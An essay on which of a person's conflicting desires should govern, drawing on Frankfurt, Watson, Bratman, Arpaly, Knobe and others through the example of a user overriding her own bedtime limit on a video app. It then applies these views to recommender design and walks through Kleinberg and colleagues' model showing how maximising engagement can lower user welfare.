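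The values answer has two main weaknesses. The first, which Watson mentions himself, is that some desires colour a person's judgement for as long as they last. At 11:40 Maya may sincerely think that another video is worth it, although she didn't think so at dinner and won't at breakfast. Watson says that this makes it hard to tell what a person's values are, and he intends his "cool moment" to help. But some things are easier to appreciate in a warm moment, and it isn't obvious that a person at breakfast is a good judge of how to spend an evening.

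Frankfurt gives two examples of the second weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes a mother who is glad to put her need for a relationship above what is best by a measure she no longer treats as decisive. He also says that if he concluded that it wasn't desirable to pursue his children's well-being, he would probably still love them and wouldn't be alienated from that love. If he's right, a person can fully identify with a desire that their own judgement doesn't support. Maya may think that sleep is the better choice and still stay up watching without inner conflict. Watson also became dissatisfied with his early view, as he later said in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987).

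### Reasoning about one's desires

Eleonore Stump's *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988) keeps Frankfurt's hierarchy but ties it to reasoning. Following Aquinas, Stump proposes that a person has a second-order volition in favour of acting on some desire only if their intellect represents acting on it, at that time and under some description, as the good to pursue. By "intellect" she means whatever does a person's reasoning, including reasoning that is hasty, invalid or unconscious. (She also reserves the term "second-order volition" for one that succeeds. On nights when Maya ends up watching, Stump would credit her only with a second-order *desire* for sleep to prevail.)

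Stump argues that the orders of desire then stop at two or three. To form a third-order volition, Maya would have to ask whether it is good to want her desire for sleep to prevail. That depends on whether the desire for sleep is good, which depends on whether sleep is good, so she would be repeating the same reasoning. Third-order desires have a separate role only when a person's feelings have not yet adjusted to a change of mind. Stump's example is a man who has left the Southern Baptists and joined a sailing club, where people drink beer after the races. He now thinks that drinking is fine, but he still has a second-order desire for a will that refuses beer. He has a third-order desire to be rid of that second-order desire, and he no longer needs it once the second-order desire fades.

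The collapse isn't quite as general as Stump suggests. Insomniacs often find that wanting to sleep keeps them awake. If this happened to Maya, she could consistently judge that sleep was good and that her strong desire for it was a nuisance. This shows that questions about a desire sometimes differ from questions about its object, but it doesn't start an infinite series.

Stump answers Irving Thalberg, who had asked why people should identify with their reflective side when their darker desires are just as much part of them. She imagines that the biblical Tamar, raped by her half-brother Amnon, bears a son who grows to look like him. One day Tamar loses her temper and hits the boy. Afterwards she could conclude that she loves him and lost control, and so side with her love, or that she hates him, and so side with her hatred. Stump says that Tamar identifies with either desire by forming a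 second-order volition in its favour, but that in another sense she is to be identified with her reasoning faculty whatever she concludes, because without it she wouldn't be a person.

That suggests that reasoning matters, but it doesn't show that every conclusion has authority. Memory may be just as essential to being a person, and some memories are still false. Because Stump allows bad reasoning to count, a thought like "I've had a long day, so I've earned another one" can be enough to give Maya a second-order volition in favour of watching. Stump's account fits how people endorse things, but it seems too easy to meet as a standard for which desire should govern.

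### Policies that hold a life together

Michael Bratman looks at how people live over months and years. In the essays in *Structures of Agency* (2007), he gives a central role to *self-governing policies*, which are policies about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. Maya's 11 pm limit could simply be a plan to put the phone down at eleven. It would express a self-governing policy if she had resolved not to treat the pull of the next video as a reason to stay up on weeknights, even though she would still feel it.

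According to Bratman, such a policy gets its authority from its role in connecting what a person thinks and does over time. People form plans, remember them and carry them out, so what they decide in March constrains what they do in June. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the idea, plans help to unite a person's successive states of mind into one agent, so whether she stands behind a motive plausibly depends on how well it fits her plans. Bratman also borrows from Frankfurt the requirement that the person be satisfied with the policy, meaning that it doesn't conflict with another of her self-governing policies. The regress stops because the policy's authority comes from its role, so no further attitude has to approve of it.

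Bratman's proposal works best for Maya's change of mind between breakfast and 11:40, which Frankfurt's 1971 account couldn't handle. Her policy is part of the structure that connects her mornings with her evenings, while a want that arises at 11:40 is not, however sincere it is, so Bratman doesn't need to claim that she is wiser at breakfast. If Maya judges that an hour of video and an hour of sleep are equally worthwhile, a policy also settles the choice, which Watson's account leaves open. Scanlon similarly says that someone with good reason to pursue any of several careers can simply adopt one, and then has reasons to do what it requires.

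But a foolish policy can also unify a person's life. For forty years, a miser may follow a policy of treating the cost of a gift as a reason against it and the pleasure it would give as no reason at all. Bratman has explained why this policy represents where the miser stands. Whether he should act on it is a separate question, and unity over time is at best one consideration in answering it. It also isn't clear how much unity a person needs. If Maya had no policy about her evenings, her life would be only a little less organised.

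### What a better-informed self would want

Another approach is to ask what a person would want if they knew more. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposes that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, he says, is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. So Lewis keeps Frankfurt's second-order attitude and adds a condition about knowledge. To find out whether another hour of videos is valuable, Maya would have to imagine it vividly, along with the hour of sleep and the morning after each, and then notice which she wanted to want. (The wish would have to be for its own sake. Otherwise Frankfurt's therapist would count as valuing the drug.)

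In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for a person depends on what such an informed adviser would want them to want in their actual circumstances. This can differ from what the adviser would want for herself. A Maya who knew everything would have no wish to watch the cleaver video, because she would already know how it ends, but she could still see that the ordinary Maya would enjoy finding out.

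There is a good case for letting these wants override ordinary ones, because people already treat ignorance as a defect in a desire. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would probably say he had never really wanted that effect. The adviser also has Maya's own temperament and attachments, so she isn't imposing a stranger's tastes. Maya's present volitions may rest on mistakes she would be glad to have corrected. She may underestimate how tired she will be, or overestimate how much sleep other people get.

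The regress doesn't return in its old form, since nobody needs a further desire to prefer being right about the facts. But the approach changes the subject slightly. Lewis is explaining what is valuable and Railton what is good for a person, and a desire can be good for Maya to act on without being one she identifies with today. Complete and vivid knowledge might also change her in ways that have little to do with correcting mistakes. Someone who could feel in advance how every possible evening would go might become bored or callous, and it isn't clear why an ordinary person should defer to her. Nor can anyone ask the informed Maya what she wants, so a person who claims to speak for her is guessing, and the guess may be influenced by their own view of what is good for her.

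### Three of Maya's evenings

These answers agree about many of Maya's evenings, but not about the following three.

She has a policy of stopping at eleven on weeknights. At 11:40 on Tuesday, she comes across a two-hour film about swordsmiths and wants, for once, to be moved by her curiosity. The policy also applies on Wednesday, when she wants to be moved by her urge to watch one more clip because she has "earned it", a thought she finds ridiculous most mornings. On Friday she has no policy and judges that an idle hour would be well worth it, but guilt left over from childhood makes her want her desire for sleep to prevail.

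| Standard | Tuesday: the film | Wednesday: one more clip | Friday: the old guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | Watch, if she is decisive | Watch, if she is decisive | Sleep, if she is decisive |
| Frankfurt, 1987 | Watch, if she believes more thought wouldn't change her mind | Unsettled, since she can predict that it would | Unsettled, since she has guilt but no reason |
| Frankfurt, 1992 | Watch, if the policy doesn't nag at her | Watch, if nothing in her resists | Unsettled, while she chafes at the guilt |
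| Watson | Watch, if she would think it worthwhile in a cool moment | Sleep | Watch |
| Stump | Watch, if her reasoning approves | Watch, since bad reasoning counts | Watch, but without full freedom until the guilt fades |
| Bratman | Sleep, unless she revises the policy | Sleep | No verdict |
| Lewis and Railton | Depends on the film and on how she would feel the next day | Sleep, most likely | Watch, most likely |

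If Tuesday's film really is worth losing two hours' sleep, and Maya would say so at breakfast, then Watson's account favours watching it. Bratman's doesn't as long as her policy stands, because wanting to be moved by curiosity isn't the same as revising the policy. She could revise it to allow, for example, an exception for anything she is unlikely to come across again, but if she finds a new exception every week, she no longer has a policy.

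The two accounts also suggest different views of what goes wrong when Maya gives in. On one traditional view, weakness of will is acting against one's present judgement of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Richard Holton's alternative, that it can be a failure to follow through on an earlier resolution. If Maya judges on Tuesday night that watching is best, and watches, she isn't weak-willed on the traditional view, but she may be on Holton's.

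Watson's answer looks better for Tuesday alone, since it seems rigid to miss something worthwhile for the sake of a general policy. But Maya also has to decide on Wednesday, and at 11:40 the two evenings may feel exactly alike to her. On both she sincerely thinks that tonight is an exception. If she is usually wrong about this, she may do better by her own values by keeping to the policy, even though she will sometimes miss a good film. Watson can accept that as a reason for her to adopt the policy and generally keep it, without accepting that the policy has any authority on a night when her judgement is sound.

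Even if the policy Maya made last month deserves her obedience, she still has to decide on Tuesday night to follow it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent who forms an intention has to treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's advice.

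## Cases where the impulse seems wiser than the endorsement

A person deciding what to do has to rely on her own judgement, but that judgement may be unsound, and it may not represent her better than the impulses it opposes. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman each treat one part of a person's psychology (her higher-order volitions, her values or her policies) as representing her. In *Praise, blame and the whole self*, Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) deny that any part has this special status. They write about praise and blame, not about which desires should govern, but their main example is awkward for the view that a person's reflective side should prevail.

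### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the river with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As Arpaly describes his reasoning in *Moral Worth*, Huck believes, like everyone around him, that Miss Watson owns Jim and that helping a slave escape is stealing. He also believes in loyalty to friends, but thinks property rights outweigh it. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none, and resolves to do what he thinks is right. When the perfect opportunity comes, he can't bring himself to do it. He decides that he is weak-willed, and that being good is so hard and thankless that he may as well stay bad.

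Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement. Arpaly calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia", because the action is right and the judgement is wrong. Whether Huck deserves credit depends on why he didn't turn Jim in. Jonathan Bennett, who brought the example into philosophy in 1974, thinks Huck was merely soft-hearted, in which case a racist boy did something good by accident. Arpaly instead reads Huck as learning from Jim's company. Jim shares his language, his superstitions and his ignorance, and although Huck never reflects on this, he begins to treat Jim as a friend, and once surprises himself by apologising to him. If Huck is reluctant because he has come to see Jim as a person, he acts for the reason that makes his action right, without knowing that it does.

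According to a 2007 discussion of Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue*, Arpaly reads Huck as also wishing he would act differently. This makes him roughly like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, moved against his will by a desire he has disowned. If people are responsible only for what they do of their own free will, Huck gets no credit for protecting Jim. Arpaly and Schroeder think he deserves credit because the action shows what he is like. They describe him as "a good boy with his heart in the right place" (quoted in Rudy-Hiller, *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*).

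Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons Bennett and Arpaly draw from it. He may be right about Twain, but Arpaly's argument requires only that a boy like the Huck she describes be possible, and she also gives more everyday examples. In one, a student waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness but loses sleep helping his classmates, and most of us would consider him kind despite his bad theory.

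Rudy-Hiller imagines the reverse case, in which Huck overcomes his reluctance and hands Jim over. Most people would blame him, even though he'd be acting against what he most deeply cares about. So someone can be blameworthy for acting on a judgement that doesn't express his "real self". One could object that this Huck must care a little about property, or he wouldn't have handed Jim over. Rudy-Hiller replies that a rule can influence people who don't care about it, such as a woman who has kept kosher since childhood and one day realises that the rules mean nothing to her.

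He objects to the claim that people are responsible *only* for what expresses their real selves. Arpaly and Schroeder treat self-expression as a matter of degree, so they could answer that a belief Huck has held all his life is at least partly his. That seems a reasonable answer, but it means that Huck's judgement, as well as his reluctance, expresses his real self to some degree.

### Emily's doctorate

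Arpaly's "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000) makes a similar argument about prudence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* retells the main example. Emily has always thought it best to do a PhD in chemistry. As the programme goes on, she grows restless and sad and loses her motivation. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and concludes that she should persevere. But her talents don't suit a career in chemistry, and the people who thrive in the programme are very different from her, so she has good reasons to leave. One day she quits on an impulse, still believing that she ought to stay.

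Arpaly thinks that Emily acts more rationally by quitting than she would have by staying. Quitting conflicts with her belief that she should persevere, but it fits many more of her beliefs and desires. "An agent's best judgment is just another belief", Arpaly writes. Watson had said much the same about second-order desires, but his own account relies on the kind of judgement to which Arpaly denies special authority.

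The blog post *acting rationally* (2019) summarises Arpaly's two replies to the objection that Emily, who couldn't have told anyone her reasons for leaving, was simply lucky. First, a tennis player has no time to deliberate during a rally, yet we call her shots brilliant rather than lucky. Second, people also change their minds without deliberating, after long exposure to evidence. Arpaly calls this "dawning". In another version of the story, Emily takes in the signs of a bad fit for three years without weighing them, until it dawns on her that she should leave.

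These replies show that people can respond to reasons without deliberating, but they don't quite show that Emily should have trusted her impulse over her judgement. The tennis player has hit thousands of balls and seen where each one landed, whereas Emily has been through only one doctorate. Unlike the tennis player, Emily has also thought about the reason behind her impulse, her unhappiness, and dismissed it.

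In a passage from *Unprincipled Virtue* that *Rational Akrasia* (2009) quotes, Arpaly says that following one's best judgement can sometimes be seriously irrational when acting against it would be only trivially irrational. She explicitly doesn't *advise* anyone to act against their judgement. If Emily decided that she ought to obey her impulse, she would have changed her judgement and would no longer be acting against it. We can therefore use the example to assess Emily afterwards, but it offers her little help in her third year, when she can't easily tell whether she is in the wrong career or just having a miserable winter of the kind many contented chemists remember.

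Traditional accounts of akrasia would say that Emily reasoned badly even though things turned out well, since she flouted her own conclusion about what she had most reason to do. Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and ‘rational’ akrasia*, sides with the traditionalists but tries to keep what is right in Arpaly's example. He contrasts two ways of stating the demand that judgement and intention agree:

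- Narrow: if you judge that you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- Wide: rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

Under the narrow version, Emily's judgement obliges her to intend to stay, however foolish the judgement is. Under the wide version, she can also meet the demand by giving up the judgement. Hinchman thinks doing so can be a form of reasoning if her persistent reluctance gives her reasonable grounds to mistrust herself. Giving it up out of forgetfulness or sheer rebelliousness would not count as reasoning.

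This is more useful than Arpaly's version because Emily can act on it before she knows how things turn out. She can treat her unhappiness as evidence about her judgement and then reconsider. Maya could do the same with her 11 pm limit. If she has overridden it on most nights for a year and rarely feels tired in the morning, she has some reason to suspect that eleven was the wrong hour. She might still conclude that it was the right hour and that she is bad at keeping to it.

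### How well a desire fits the rest of a person

Arpaly and Schroeder appeal to the whole self instead of a privileged part of it. On their account, an action reflects on a person to the degree that the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated with the rest of her personality. Beliefs and desires are well integrated when they run deep and don't conflict with her other deep states. Whether a motive came from reflection or from appetite makes no difference.

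Suppose that Maya calls all her late-night use of the app a waste of time. Some of that time goes to restoration videos. She has mended things since she was a child, keeps her grandfather's tools and often talks to her sister about removing rust. Some nights she also gets drawn into arguments in the comments, although she hates quarrels and never thinks about them the next day. She disowns both desires equally, but by the standard of integration, her desire to watch the videos is far more her own than her desire to argue.

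A second-order volition still counts under the whole-self view, as one state among many. If Maya deeply wants not to be moved by a desire, that conflict makes the desire less integrated, so the view will often match Frankfurt's. An unwilling addict's craving typically clashes with his plans, his affections and his opinion of himself, and it reflects little of him on either view. The two views differ when a person's rejection of a desire is shallow or goes against most of what the person cares about, as Huck's does on Arpaly's reading.

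Integration also avoids the regress that troubled Frankfurt. How well a desire fits with a person's other states is a fact about those states, so she doesn't need a further attitude to approve of it. But the account doesn't explain why an integrated desire should *govern*. Arpaly mentions people with liberal opinions who cross the road when they see someone of a different race. The fear that makes a man do this may be old, deep and connected with much else in him. The fear is then his, and he may deserve blame for acting on it, but nobody would conclude that he ought to act on it. Huck's impulse is worth following because it responds to the fact that Jim is a person. *Moral Worth* therefore bases praise on responsiveness to moral reasons, not on integration.

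### Quirks that people reject and keep

Some people think a desire is unreasonable and still regard it as characteristic of them. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, names this problem after the neurotic characters in Allen's films. In one of her examples, Sally is afraid of flying, though she knows that planes are far safer than cars and drives every day without worrying. But she sees the fear as an important part of who she is, and when she plans a holiday, she takes it as a good reason to drive.

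Sally passes Frankfurt's test because she wants her fear to move her, and it does. Bratman's account gives the same result if she has a policy of treating the fear as a reason. Killmister objects that both accounts miss Sally's ambivalence, because she is acting on an attitude that she criticises. A theory based only on whether Sally feels alienated from her fear would make the opposite mistake and imply that the fear isn't hers to act on.

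Killmister's solution is to separate two kinds of endorsement. A person can regard an attitude as *reasonable*, meaning that it doesn't fall short of her standard for such attitudes. She can also regard it as a *reason for action*. Sally regards her fear as unreasonable but still as a reason for action. Conversely, someone may regard her anger at a friend as reasonable but refuse to treat it as a reason for action.

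The distinction also separates two kinds of unwilling addict in Frankfurt's sense. One might think the drug is desirable but that his health and family matter more. Another might reject the craving as a reason and also find it senseless. Killmister calls this second addict "doubly unwilling" and thinks he is less autonomous than the first, because he acts on a desire he has rejected in both ways.

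Killmister argues that merely having an unreasonable fear makes Sally less autonomous, because governing oneself includes shaping what one feels, and Sally falls short by her own standard. Not everyone will agree, and the claim sounds demanding given how hard fears are to change. But Killmister's distinction is useful even to someone who rejects this claim. If Maya says that her taste for cleaver videos is ridiculous, she is saying that it fails some standard of hers, perhaps about how adults should spend their time. She hasn't said that she would rather not act on it, and she may like being the kind of person who watches them.

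### Three versions of Sandra

Philosophers usually test theories like these against their intuitions about which desires are a person's own. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that these intuitions have little to do with what the person endorses. He gives three versions of an example about a woman named Sandra. In the first, she craves heroin and wishes she didn't. In the second, she has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and fit in with friends who use the drug. In the third, she is a student who strongly wants to study subject A, but on reflection she always concludes that she should focus on subject B and wants to stop wanting A.

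| Sandra's urge | What she wants on reflection | Where people tend to place her true self, according to Knobe |
|---|---|---|
| To take heroin | To be rid of the craving | With her reflective wish |
| To avoid heroin | To be rid of the aversion | With the urge |
| To study A | To focus on B | With the urge |

People do not always side with Sandra's reflective wish, as they would if they located her true self by what she endorses. Knobe explains the two heroin cases by a general tendency to think that a person's true self draws her towards what is good. Observers who think heroin is bad therefore put Sandra's true self on whichever side opposes it. He designed the student case so that neither desire would seem especially good or bad, and he reports that most people then favour the unreflective urge. His post gives no sample sizes or percentages for any of the three cases, so the size of that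 majority is unclear.

The general tendency is better documented. In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019) ran six experiments in which 3,620 participants in the United States read short stories and rated how much a character had changed. For the first, they recruited 289 people online and kept 235 after exclusions. Each participant read about a man named Jim who had either become addicted to drugs or recovered from an addiction, then answered four questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, about how far he had become a different person. The average was 74.40 for the Jim who became addicted and 65.05 for the Jim who recovered, a moderate difference (0.45 standard deviations). Many individual answers in the two groups must have overlapped.

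Earp and colleagues point out that the first result may not reflect a moral judgement, since people may think that a drug changes someone and that stopping it returns him to normal. So they varied the moral side of the story in the later experiments. In the second, they described a drug with the same physical effects as a medicine to some participants and as an addictive drug to others. The results gave the moral explanation some support, though with ambiguities. In the third, they told participants that Jim had become morally better or worse, and participants saw more change of identity when he got worse. In the fourth, which they preregistered, they repeated this with four new stories and also asked whether the character had moved closer to his "true self" or further from it. The answers again fitted the idea that people regard the true self as good.

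These experiments concern changes over time, and the story in the first doesn't mention whether Jim wanted to have his craving. They support Knobe's explanation of the heroin cases but don't test it directly against second-order desires. A study by Newman, Bloom and Knobe comes closer, because it describes a man whose true self could be seen in either his feelings or another side of him. In a blog post about the study, Oxford University Press (2015) concludes that observers' existing moral views seem to determine which side they consider his true self.

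The student case needs more care than Knobe gives it. Sandra stays up at night reading about A and writes about it in her journal, which suggests a deep and lasting interest. People might therefore side with the urge because it seems better integrated with the rest of her, as Arpaly and Schroeder would predict. Many people also approve of students who follow their passions, so the example isn't neutral. The reversed heroin case has a similar complication. Sandra wants to lose her aversion only because her friends use the drug, so observers may doubt that the wish is really hers.

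### From attribution to authority

Even if Knobe is right about all three cases, he has described how observers decide what belongs to someone's true self, not which of Sandra's desires ought to govern her. She might have good reason to study subject B even if most people associate her true self with subject A. Frankfurt was describing a relation between a person and her own desires, which can exist whether or not observers notice it.

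However, the experiments weaken one source of support for Frankfurt's account. His unwilling addict is persuasive partly because it seems obvious that the craving isn't really the addict's own. If readers would say that about almost any craving for heroin, whatever the addict thought of it, the example is weaker evidence that second-order volitions matter.

Huck's case is open to the same suspicion. Nearly every modern reader wants Jim to go free, and so will be inclined to see Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in as the real Huck. Emily's case is only slightly less suspect, because Arpaly tells us that quitting is good for her before asking what we think of her impulse. To test whether impulses can represent a person as well as judgements do, we should also consider a version of Emily's case in which her choice makes no difference to her welfare. The arguments about regress and integration don't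 depend on these sympathies, and they still count against letting reflection automatically override impulse.

### The designer's own approval

A designer who builds a model of Maya is one more observer. If the designer thinks that sleep is good and that cleaver videos are a waste of time, Maya's 11 pm limit will seem to reflect what she really wants, and her nightly override will seem like a lapse. The designer may be right, but would probably have the same impression if wrong. Doctors who judge whether a patient's wish is authentic run a similar risk.

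One way to check is to compare Maya with a hypothetical user, Daniel, who has the same kind of conflict over a more admired activity. Daniel is learning Portuguese on his phone. He sleeps badly, so he sets an 11 pm limit on the language app, and he overrides it as often as Maya overrides hers. A design team might readily say that Maya's limit shows what she really wants, but that Daniel's late-night studying shows what he really wants. If the two records are otherwise alike, the team is reporting its own opinion of videos and Portuguese. Similarly, if a company pays people to label which of a user's wants the user endorses, a system trained on those labels might learn what the labellers approve of.

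The content of a desire is some evidence of whether a person endorses it. Knobe suggests that philosophers came to connect endorsement with the true self because the urges people reject are usually bad ones. If that correlation holds, a designer who knows nothing else about a user could reasonably guess that she is more likely to disown a craving for cigarettes than a craving for exercise. But the guess will be wrong for a contented smoker, and for a runner who is trying to stop training on an injured knee.

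Arpaly's cases also give the designer a reason not to treat Maya's limit as final. Her overrides might be evidence against her plan, as Emily's unhappiness was against hers. But Arpaly can stipulate that Emily's talents lie elsewhere, while a recommender has only a record of what Maya watched and when. That record can justify asking her whether eleven still suits her, but not concluding that her impulse is wiser than her plan. A company that earns money from her viewing has an obvious motive to draw that conclusion.

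The designer may still believe that Maya would be better off asleep, and her health may be a good reason to build an app that helps her sleep. The designer should defend the app on those grounds. If the user model instead records sleep as Maya's endorsed preference, a decision that someone else made for her will look like her own.

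## Behaviour as the standard, and where it misleads

A designer could avoid judging Maya's wants by having the app serve whatever she chooses. It shows her more cleaver videos if she keeps watching them and fewer if she stops. Nobody at the company then needs to have an opinion about sleep or find out what Maya thinks of her own desires.

### The case for trusting choices

The best argument for this policy is about who gets to decide which of a person's desires should prevail. Lyngs and colleagues imagine a boardroom discussion in which Randy, an executive, defends behaviour as the standard. He grants that people may sometimes be torn, but asks what entitles his colleagues to choose between their desires. When the company's ethicist suggests replacing cat videos with poetry for users who wish they read more of it, he answers that people have to live with the consequences of falling short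 of their ideals. His answer is harsh, but he has a point, because anyone who overrules Maya's choices in the name of her deeper wants has to say which wants are deeper.

Choosing something also requires people to give something up, which stating a preference does not. Maya can tell an assistant that she'd like to see more documentaries, but watching one takes ninety minutes. One of the three researchers who wrote *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues) describes the same pattern among Netflix users generally, who fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream lowbrow ones.

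This argument is stronger for some choices than for others. Maya gives up money when she pays for a subscription and a little effort when she searches for a video by name. When the next video starts by itself, she gives up nothing at that moment, though watching it leaves her tired the next day. So the argument supports trusting purchases and searches much more than minutes watched on autoplay, and it also supports taking a hard-to-override time limit seriously.

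Behavioural data is also plentiful. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than engagement records. Morewedge and colleagues think designers rely far too heavily on behaviour, but even they say stated preferences couldn't fully replace it, because people often can't explain what they prefer. Behaviour can also reveal wants that nobody would think to state, as with Maya, who would hardly have asked for cleaver videos before she had seen one.

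Randy's own proposal is less pure than his speeches. To catch addiction, he would occasionally ask users how far they are doing what they most want to be doing, on a scale from 1 to 10. Once he allows that, behaviour is no longer his only standard. (Asked at 11:40, Maya might well say 10.)

### No consistent self underneath

People's choices often depend on circumstances that seem irrelevant. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) give examples in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. In another, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they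 chose after lunch.

Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this "preference purification" and argue that it presupposes an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner trapped inside a psychological shell that interferes with its decisions.

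Their main example is a man called Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake has the more prominent place on the counter, and fruit when the fruit does. The director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's true preference. So she imagines SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi. The argument then goes like this:

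1. SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.
2. These facts may not settle which is better overall. Nobody has shown that some procedure always turns them into a single ranking.
3. If they don't settle it, he has no preference between cake and fruit.
4. He still feels Joe's inclination to take whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by following it.
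5. So his choice can depend on the display as well, and the director has learned nothing about what Joe "really" prefers.

A ranking that SuperReasoner made up to fill the gap would not be a preference Joe already had, even if rationality required SuperReasoner to rank every pair of options.

It also does not help to identify the inner agent with System 2, the slow and reflective side of the mind in some psychological theories. Infante and colleagues point out that the fast, automatic System 1 evolved first, so it should be able to produce reasonably coherent actions unaided. System 2 came later and may mainly assist when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

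*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how well the person reasons. This may well remove the need for an inner agent. It is less clear that it supplies the missing preference, because a person can know that $7.12 and $3.12 don't fit together without knowing which to give up.

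Infante and colleagues accept that people make mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, and they allow that a two-system model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit. Maya sets a limit and then overrides it, so she is more like that drug user than like Joe, who has no settled view about cake. Their argument therefore counts against inferring a hidden preference for sleep merely because Maya chooses differently at breakfast and at midnight, but not against taking seriously a resolution she has made.

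The argument largely doesn't apply to Frankfurt's test either, because the test uses the second-order volitions a person already has, not those she would have if she reasoned perfectly. But Maya's second-order volitions could vary with the hour, as her choices do. The argument applies more to the informed selves that Lewis and Railton imagine, because a perfectly informed Maya might have no settled preference either.

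Infante and colleagues would rather respect people's choices without looking for preferences behind them. They suggest that people who know their choices depend on context might still want others to respect those choices. This approach works well for deciding what Maya should be free to do. For instance, the app could keep both the videos and a strict time limit within easy reach. But the recommender also has to play something next, and like the cafeteria director, it can't avoid giving one item the prominent place.

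### A model of the divided user

In practice, platforms use engagement to decide which of a user's preferences to serve. Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They deliberately leave out profit so that any harm in the model comes from the platform's mistaken beliefs about its users.

For Maya, who watches one video after another, the model's impulsive and forward-looking systems work like this:

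- Each video is worth *v* on average to the forward-looking system, as long as that system is still interested.
- After each video it stays interested with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to it.
- Each video takes up time that Maya could have used for something else, such as sleep, and that time is worth *W*.
- Each video appeals to the impulsive system with probability *p*. If it does, Maya goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the forward-looking system decides whether she stays.

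Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content and *q* its "span".

A session has two phases. In the first, Maya is still interested. She watches one video for certain, reaches a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on. The expected number of videos in this phase is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*), and each gives her a net benefit of *v* − *W*.

The second phase starts when her forward-looking system has had enough. If the last video appealed to her impulsive system, she watches another anyway, and she continues until one fails to appeal. The expected number of extra videos is *p* + *p*² + …, or *p*/(1 − *p*). Each of them costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two phases gives her expected session length *T* and her expected utility *S*:

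$$
E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}
$$

The forward-looking system can foresee all this. If the expression for *S* is negative, Maya doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9, and that the company changes only the moreishness of the feed.

| Moreishness *p* | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Maya's utility |
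|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If the company switches from a feed with *p* = 0.5 to one with *p* = 0.8, the average session grows from 11 videos to 14, a rise of 27%, while Maya's utility falls from 4 to 1. In an experiment that compared the two feeds by session length, the feed that is worse for Maya would score higher.

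With these numbers, engagement peaks at *p* = 5/6, where the average session lasts 15 videos and Maya's utility is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed that maximises engagement gives the user no benefit. If the company raises *p* any further, Maya abruptly quits after a long series of apparent improvements. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), which presents a simulator of users' viewing, describes a commercial use uncomfortably close to this: a platform could use the simulator to schedule content so that adults keep coming back "without reaching the threshold of burnout".

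In the model, an impulsive choice can still be a wanted one. At *p* = 0.8, Maya's impulsive system keeps her watching after four videos in five, but her forward-looking system favoured watching ten of the fourteen videos. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) warns that behavioural data disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that people regret most of what they watch.

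### When engagement is a sound guide

The company could also have lengthened Maya's sessions by improving its videos. If *p* stays at zero and *q* rises from 0.9 to about 0.93, the company again observes an average session of 14 videos, but Maya's utility is 7 instead of 1.

Which of these happens depends on the content the company can choose from. Kleinberg and colleagues call the range of attainable combinations of *p*, *q* and *v* a "content manifold". The company can't observe these quantities directly, so it changes features it can see, such as a video's topic, without knowing how the changes affect them.

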